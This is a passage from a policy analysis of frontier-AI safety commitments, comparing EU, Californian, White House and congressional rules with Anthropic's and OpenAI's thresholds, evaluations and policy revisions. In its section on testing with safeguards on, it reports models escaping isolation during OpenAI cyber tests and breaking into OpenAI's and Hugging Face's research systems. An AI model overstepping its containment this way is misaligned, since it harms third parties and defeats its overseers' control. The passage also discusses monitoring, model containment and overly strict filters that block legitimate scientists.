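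### The European code

The EU AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the act.

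Under the code, a developer defines tiers of risk and decides in advance what level it would accept. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must take further steps, which can include keeping the model off the market or withdrawing it. This is an if-then commitment backed by a regulator. OpenAI's "not deployed unless" wording appears in the document it wrote to comply with the code.

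The developer still draws up the tiers and makes the first judgment, so the code shares some of the weakness of SB 53. But the European Commission can investigate, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined about $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

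### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a framework under which the government reviews frontier models. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A secret rule may still influence the companies, but outsiders cannot check whether a model met the conditions or whether the government applied them consistently.

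On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary commitments. The White House has since given it deadlines. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the task force in charge, the Super Intelligence Force, answers to the president and is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

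These duties depend on the calendar, as the pandemic's emergency benefits did, rather than on what a model can do. A date is easy to check, and a company can't avoid it by postponing a test. But a deadline for hiring an auditor doesn't specify what happens if the auditor finds that a model is dangerous, and a company that misses the deadline breaks only a voluntary promise.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

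Three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing rule like this, a developer that lacks test evidence doesn't get approval. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official.

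Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It revises a bipartisan bill from July that emphasized public reporting, independent audits and uniform national rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the July bill's Republican sponsor, has not formally joined the new version.

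The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three and the only one with support from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people.

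The draft is also the first to address the pace of development. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

By itself, a limit on growth has the same weakness as a lookback, because a developer could stay within it every year and still reach a dangerous capability. The extra time would be valuable if companies used it to improve their safeguards, but the government would still need a fixed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The draft's safety standards could set one.

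The bill's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The Next Web reported in October that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be difficult if the evidence were uncertain, whereas MONITOR would require the developer to get permission to release a model.

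### The six parts compared

The table sets out the main commitments by the six things an if-then commitment has to specify. The SAFE AI Act is a draft, the accord has been agreed, and the others are in force.

| Commitment | Indicator | Threshold | Measurer | Response | Switching off | Authority to amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to delay | Automation of research; rivals' progress and safeguards | Models could replace research staff, or progress doubles in speed; good evidence about rivals | Anthropic | Delay development and release | Safeguards are good enough, or the lead is gone | Anthropic's board |
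| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack | High or Critical | OpenAI | No release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capabilities that could cause severe harm | Critical Capability Levels | Google DeepMind, sometimes with outsiders | Plans to reduce the risk | No halt in its website summary | Google DeepMind |
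| EU code of practice | Systemic risk | Tiers set by the developer | Developer, under the Commission's supervision | Reduce the risk, hold back or withdraw the model | Remaining risk is acceptable | EU for the code; developer for its tiers |
| California's SB 53 | Computing used in training; revenue | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million | Developer | Publish a policy and follow it | None | Legislature for the law; developer for its policy |
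| White House accord | The date | December 31, 2026; January 31, 2027 | White House task force | Safety teams, auditors, minimum controls | None | White House and the companies |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Test results; growth in capabilities | Standards and limits set by government | Government evaluators | Block release; limit the pace | When the government is satisfied | Congress for the law; regulator for the standards |

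The thresholds that outsiders could most easily check have the mildest consequences. Anyone who knew a model's training figures could tell whether it had crossed California's threshold, but crossing it only requires the developer to write and follow a policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises could delay a company's most valuable product, but they depend on phrases such as "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimized", which the company itself interprets. Extended Benefits combined a numerical threshold with a costly response, but it relied on official unemployment figures.

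## Can a dangerous AI capability be measured well enough to act as a trigger?

Developers can measure dangerous capabilities well enough to show that a weak AI model lacks them, but not well enough to show whether a strong one has them. The best models now do well on most of the tests that developers wrote for this purpose, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks once they could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic still judges that its models fall short of the threshold for automated AI research, but admits that its evidence is getting weaker. Training compute is much easier to measure, but a fixed limit on it becomes a less reliable guide to capability as training methods improve.

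### Four indicators

A capability evaluation for biological weapons starts from the steps a weapon-maker would have to complete. Evaluators write questions or harmless tasks that resemble some of those steps, let the model attempt them, and compare its score with an expert's. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) includes knowledge questions about bioweapons, long virology tasks, attempts to get past DNA-order screening, and short computational biology tasks.

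A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is good evidence that a model is harmless, but a high score is harder to interpret, because answering questions about a weapon is far easier than coaching a novice through building one. Karnofsky made this point in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), when models still did badly enough on easy tests for the results to be reassuring. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Once all the leading models score near the top of a test, the test is saturated and can't show whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last.

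Evaluators can also miss abilities that a model has. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its policy's update log that some evaluations had left out basic techniques that a determined user would try, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026).

An uplift trial measures more directly how much a model helps a novice make a weapon. Researchers give the model to one group of novices but not to another, and compare how far each group gets with part of the job. These trials are slow and expensive, and researchers can't let the participants finish. The results are also easy to misread. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic cites a study in which models from 2025 gave an uplift of 1.42 times. If a model multiplied a novice's chance of making a weapon by 1.42, a 1 percent chance would rise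 to about 1.4 percent, far below the 10 percent in Karnofsky's example, but an 8 percent chance would rise to more than 11 percent. Mowshowitz worries more about people doing what they previously couldn't than about people getting somewhat faster at what they already could, and an average uplift doesn't show which is happening.

Karnofsky proposed preparing a "limit eval" for each threshold, meaning the hardest test anyone could run in practice. For a weapons threshold, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show that. Karnofsky argued that the developer of a model that passes should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

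Expert judgment can cover capabilities that no test measures. Specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model, or people who work with it every day estimate what it could replace. But experts disagree, and there are often very few of them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had accelerated robotics research by about 10 percent, based on an interview with one person.

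Training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model, measures effort. A developer can calculate it before training starts, which is impossible with the other three measures. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI has proposed using another general measure, perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it would at least reflect what the model learned, though it wouldn't show whether the model had learned anything about pathogens.

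### The precaution of May 2025

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stricter safeguards for a model if it reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below one. Claude Opus 4 met the second condition. Anthropic explained that, because the model's scores were improving, the company could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. When it released Opus 4 with the safeguards on, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not established that the model would help them.

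Anthropic's rule suited a danger that was hard to measure, because it let an inconclusive test count as a reason to act. By contrast, a state pays nothing under Extended Benefits (EB) until its figures show that unemployment is high.

The rule was also fairly easy to follow because the safeguards were ready. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had decided to start on them while its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them. If Opus 4 had needed a safeguard that nobody had built yet, the same doubt would have meant a delay, and Anthropic would have been much more tempted to find the tests reassuring.

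In hindsight, the precaution looks justified. Anthropic still had no compelling evidence in early 2026 that the risk was high. But according to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, has probably crossed the same threshold. The model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. At worst, the safeguards came one or two model generations too soon, and Anthropic got some practice at running them.

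A rule like this tends to stay in force. If a set of tests can't rule out a dangerous capability in one model, it can't rule it out in a better one either, so every later model needs the same safeguards whatever it can actually do. That is tolerable when the safeguard is a filter on conversations about pathogens. If the rule required a halt instead, the developer might never be able to resume.

### Judging thresholds after the tests saturate

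Cyberattack is probably the easiest dangerous capability to test, because a model can carry out the whole attack on a computer. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). On August 7, 2026, after several days of tests and consultation with experts, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. This doubt was enough for OpenAI to tighten security at once and pause work on Astra that did not meet the new standard.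 Further tests resolved the doubt, and 25 days later OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

Tests of automated AI research have held up less well. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had already saturated most tests of its ability to work independently, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic looked three months ahead and allowed for modest improvements to the tools around the model. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but conceded that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

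METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person makes up 6 percent of the sample. Anthropic's argument also overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before it could automate all of it.

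METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. This is a sensible way to check a past judgment, but it can't serve as a trigger, because the absence of such reports only becomes informative months after the model's release.

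By August, Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model, which it called Model 2. Anthropic again judged that the research threshold had not been crossed, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (the report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Anthropic did have a newer test, CoBench, which draws on technical problems that its staff had solved in the past. A model has to find the root cause of each one. Mowshowitz reports these scores:

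| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

This resembles EB's numerical threshold, but the numbers are less reliable than they seem. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so the scores understate how much of the original work the models can do. The 85 percent is the company's own estimate and doesn't appear in its policy. Anthropic's general capability index put Model 2 only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of ordinary progress. The index therefore showed only a small step toward replacing researchers, although the other indicator showed a big one.

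Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" a capable team. Since May 2026, it has covered a model that can "functionally substitute" for one of the few specialists such a team would need. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its models may now significantly help such teams but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding might well have meant that the threshold had been crossed.

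Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording is clearer, since evaluators can imagine a test of whether a model does a particular specialist's job, whereas "significantly" is open to many readings. But it is also narrower, and although Mowshowitz accepts substitution for scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, he worries about ignoring all the other ways a model could help.

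### Dangerous compared with what?

An AI threshold has the same fault as the EB lookback if it counts only the danger a model adds beyond what other models already make possible.

Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon without AI, and successive generations of models raise it to 4, 7, 10 and 13 percent. A developer promises safeguards for any model that adds at least 5 percentage points to that chance. Each generation adds only 3 points compared with the models already available, so none would require safeguards by that measure. If the comparison is with having no AI, the second generation adds 6 points and would require them.

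Policies have differed on the baseline for measuring added risk. Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, used "today's baseline", such as search engines and textbooks. Google's early framework described a model that helped a non-expert cause harm "compared to other means". If last year's chatbots count as other means, that baseline rises with every release.

Anthropic's current threshold for new weapons avoids the problem with a footnote, which specifies that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic training, but it does not specify what they would otherwise have. The accompanying recommendation, that such people should not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, does not specify a baseline either.

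There is a real argument for the moving baseline. If three rivals already offer the same dangerous help, a company that withholds its model makes the world only slightly safer and may lose customers. But each rival can make the same argument, so all four models stay on the market. The argument concerns what one company can achieve alone, not whether the models are dangerous. Anthropic's policy treats these as separate questions. The company may cite its rivals to justify going ahead, but it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if its own contribution is small.

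One rule in the same policy resembles a lookback but mostly avoids the fault. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model if the model's risks from sabotage or automated research "significantly exceed" those of every model it has already analyzed in public. That baseline doesn't change until Anthropic publishes another analysis, so a series of small improvements still triggers the rule once their combined effect on risk is significant.

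### Testing with the safeguards on

EB switched off in Minnesota partly because the trigger didn't count people already receiving EB. An AI policy would make the same mistake if it measured a model's danger after safeguards had reduced it, then concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary.

Anthropic's risk reports discuss whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and also estimate the risk left after safeguards. A model can cross a threshold and still get a low risk estimate. For example, Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, but Anthropic put the catastrophic risk from it at "very low but not negligible". Read alone, that estimate could make the safeguards seem unnecessary. This does no harm as long as Anthropic keeps its promise to maintain them even when the estimated remaining risk is low.

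Such an estimate also depends on how well the developer knows its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logs. Anthropic's February 2026 report, which rated the risk as very low, did not consider these platforms.

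Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its estimate for February from very low to low, and thought similar gaps were more likely to exist. The capability finding needed no correction because it did not depend on the filters.

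OpenAI runs its cyber tests with reduced safeguards, which is the right way to find out what a model can do but is also dangerous. In the tests that led to what OpenAI calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, its models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Surveying households doesn't risk raising unemployment, but a developer that tests a model's full abilities has to contain the model before knowing how strong it is.

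### A compute threshold that loses its meaning

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Suppose a model trained with exactly that many can help a novice make a weapon. As training methods improve, developers will be able to produce the same ability with fewer operations, but the law's threshold will stay the same.

How fast this happens depends on the yearly gain in efficiency. The threefold gain in Anthropic's policy is an illustration, not a measurement, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

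| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |

After two years at the middle rate, a model as dangerous as one trained at California's threshold would need only a ninth as much computation. After three years, it would need less than the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The largest developers would still be covered because they keep training bigger models, but smaller ones could build an equally dangerous model without crossing either threshold.

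Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year to keep pace, but someone would have to estimate how fast to lower it, and the law would cover more and more harmless models. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for new legislation, combined with a test of revenue or research spending. It acknowledged that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. OpenAI already treats compute and capability separately, using the legal compute thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework but not relying on them in its Preparedness Framework.

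Compute is still useful for deciding whom to regulate. Before the models exist, a regulator can use it to draw up a short list of developers that ought to test them. But compute would be a poor substitute for those tests as a trigger for safeguards.

### How old is the reading?

The Extended Benefits (EB) program takes ten weeks to respond to a jump in unemployment, and an AI model can go from a training run to heavy use in less time than that.

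Anthropic initially required comprehensive tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. This reasoning has some merit, since a rushed test can miss a capability just as a late one can. The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and its information may be 30 days old when published. The report of August 14, 2026 described Anthropic's models as of July 15.

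Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model in internal use, it must publish within 30 days of "determining" that the model poses significantly greater risks. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that decision rather than when internal use begins, so a slow evaluation delays the deadline.

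Internal use matters because two of Anthropic's four thresholds, sabotage and automated research, concern what a model could do inside an AI company. Testing that ends just before public release comes too late for those risks. Anthropic now reviews a model before its staff start using it, and it first tried Model 2 in places with better controls. But Mowshowitz writes that this early review is much shorter than the later one and consists mostly of discussions among senior people, with evidence largely from earlier versions of the model. By the time of the August report, staff were using Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data, though it had not been through the full set of tests.

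OpenAI had the same problem with Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company began to monitor every use of the model with tools only after August 7, when it concluded that Astra might be Critical. Astra presumably had the same capabilities in the days before, while the tests were running.

Models can also become more capable after testing, as users find better ways to prompt them and developers connect them to new tools. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In one area, the company didn't design its tests to establish that margin, and it later dropped the number because nobody could predict confidently how capability would grow. Karnofsky's advice to trigger safeguards early still seems right, but no one knows how early they need to be triggered.

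The research threshold also lags, because a change in the pace of AI progress takes months to show up. If AI were speeding up its own development, those months would be the most dangerous. The policy lets Anthropic act when it *expects* the pace to double, which helps if someone is willing to make that forecast.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A developer that can't measure a capability precisely has to decide whether it would rather risk adding safeguards to a safe model or leaving them off a dangerous one. Suppose safeguards would cost $1 billion in delays, computing and lost customers, and a dangerous model without them would do $20 billion of damage on average. The safeguards are then worth having if there is more than a one in 20 chance that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky looked for capabilities that could plausibly cause a catastrophe costing over $100 billion. When the possible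 damage is that large, even a fairly small chance of it can justify expensive precautions, so a good trigger will produce many false alarms.

False alarms do have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing used to run the models it monitors. In August 2026 it also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, though this was partly a response to the Hugging Face incident. Filters against biological weapons can block legitimate scientists, and Mowshowitz calls the ones on Mythos 5 "draconian". These drawbacks are hard to measure afterward, because a developer that adds safeguards rarely learns what would have happened without them.

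The two companies have tended to accept false alarms where the response was not too burdensome. Doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold was enough to prompt filters on Opus 4 and tighter security around Astra. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out the research threshold in February 2026, it kept its promise to write a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Writing a report is a small burden, so a few unnecessary ones do little harm.

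Anthropic will treat the current research threshold as met only "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, and no promise to delay applies until then. In 2025, by contrast, failing to show that a model was safely below a threshold had the same effect as crossing it. The change makes Anthropic less likely to raise a false alarm but more likely to miss a model that has crossed the threshold, for a capability that it expects could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

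## What happened when AI commitments became costly to keep?

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, when its leaders thought they might have to keep it within two years. OpenAI kept its rule but reserved the right to relax it if a rival was less careful. Later that year both companies held back their most advanced models for weeks at a time, though in most cases no written threshold required them to. Governments repealed or tried to postpone several AI rules, though the US Senate refused to block state laws. Companies and governments have so far tended to weaken the obligations they set in advance. Much of the caution in 2026 instead came from decisions made at the time, often after something had gone wrong.

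### The promise of 2023

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with the required safeguards. It planned to test for danger each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If the danger was real, it would resume training only once the next level of security was in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights at once, and senior managers would consider deleting them.

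Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It expected its requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. It anticipated the argument that its rivals' models were just as dangerous, and refused to consider those models when judging its own, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic repeated the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards in October 2024, and again in May 2025. Around that promise, though, it kept changing the rules. These are the main changes in Anthropic's change log:

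| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; signs of self-replication lead to more tests instead of safeguards | Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below a threshold; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs |
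| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; security against state attackers becomes a recommendation | Regular risk reports that also cover internal models; public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Narrower thresholds for new weapons and automated research; complete risk reports go to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report |

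In 2024 Anthropic loosened some rules and tightened others that mattered just as much. The duty to show that a model was safely below a threshold led it to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Since February 2026, the changes that loosened the rules have mostly concerned what Anthropic must do about a dangerous model, while those that tightened them have mostly concerned what it must tell people.

Anthropic had promised security that would stop most attackers other than states, including sophisticated employees. In May 2025, the month it first had to meet this standard, it narrowed the standard slightly by excluding those employees. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That is plausible, but Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,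 also calls protection against such employees unrealistic in the time the company had. So the amendment both corrected the standard and spared Anthropic from missing it, and an outsider can't tell which purpose mattered more.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Karnofsky led the policy rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. His main argument is that Anthropic had promised something it couldn't do. Most people understood the old policy to require security against state-backed attackers once models reached its higher thresholds for weapons and AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down just as drastically.

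Karnofsky also thought that a pause would achieve little. Anthropic might be unable either to show that a model was safe or to convince anyone else that it was dangerous. If it paused anyway, he expected most people to think it was crying wolf and some rivals to treat the pause as an opportunity. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

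As part of his defense, Karnofsky says that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. If he is right, a severe consequence can make a trigger less likely to fire, because the people who assess the indicator know what will follow. States that pay half the cost of Extended Benefits (EB) have less room to give in to such pressure, since they calculate their unemployment rates by a fixed formula.

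Karnofsky cites work on jailbreak defenses as evidence that milder pressure can work. The old policy required strong defenses against people seeking help with weapons, which was hard but achievable, and this requirement got many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on work that some would otherwise have put off. He says that preparations for security against states, which was not achievable, lacked the same urgency.

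Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would have paused, but they argue that its promise to do so made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Anthropic would not achieve the same effect by publishing a risk report in which it called the danger unacceptable and then justified releasing the model anyway. The critics also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

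Chris Painter, the director of policy at METR, reviewed an early draft of the new policy. He told TIME that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). That is an odd time to remove a promise to wait for those methods, although it is also when the company would give up the most by waiting.

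Williams and Freund still reached a fairly positive view. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used its escape clause later, or dropped it openly. Using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred dropping the promise openly, though they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

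An amendment is more believable as a repair, rather than a way to avoid the commitment, if it comes well before any model is near the threshold. Here the timing is mixed. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. The removal was less serious than it looks, because crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models but not, by itself, a pause. Anthropic was already writing similar reports voluntarily.

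Anthropic's policy change is harder to defend for the weapons threshold. By August, the company believed that its models might significantly help expert teams design new weapons. Under the 2025 policy, a finding like that could have required a pause, so Anthropic may have dropped its promise only about six months before it would have had to keep it. Karnofsky foresaw this kind of objection and rightly argued that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal, though six months ahead isn't very early either.

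### OpenAI's rival-release clause

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates to December 2023. The first version let OpenAI release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and keep developing only those rated "high" or lower. The April 2025 version lets work continue at every risk level as long as OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimized the risk.

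That version also included the clause about rivals, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

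These conditions are better than nothing, especially the public announcement, but the last two are weak. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60 percent. OpenAI could let its filters fall to 70 percent and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that this hardly raised the overall risk, since anyone who wanted dangerous help could already get it from the rival. A third company with the same clause could then do the same.

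Anthropic has had exceptions for rivals too, and they have widened over time:

| Exception | What has to happen | What the company owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help in defending against it | Consult governments and explain the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |
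| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm, announce and limit the change |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing: the promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every comparable rival is safe | Explain in a risk report how its models and safeguards compare with rivals' |

In 2023, Anthropic's promise applied except in an emergency, but by 2026 it applied only if the company had favorable evidence about its rivals. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others do well or are far behind.

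OpenAI's clause seems to have survived so far. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. But the clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, and at the end of September it was still working out how to codify its new training rules. There is no sign that OpenAI used the clause in 2026, and it added safeguards that year instead.

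The people who apply the framework may also have changed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### Did companies keep the promises they still had?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the Biden administration. They broke each promise into criteria and looked for public evidence that a company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

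A zero in this study means that a company published no evidence, so some of the 11 may have had good security without disclosing it. Most of the promises were also easy to keep, such as sharing information and testing models before release. It is discouraging that many companies don't show they keep even these promises, but the scores can't tell us what companies do when keeping a promise would stop a product.

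Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found four cases where it had not met the policy's literal requirements. Three were the late tests, the missing techniques and the unproven safety buffer. In the fourth, it had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an amendment. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it resolved three of the four by changing the policy, and for the missing techniques it mainly promised to do better. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

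### The halts of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described slowing AI development as something for the world to arrange. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic thought it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, while OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules. Within six months, each company had slowed down on its own.

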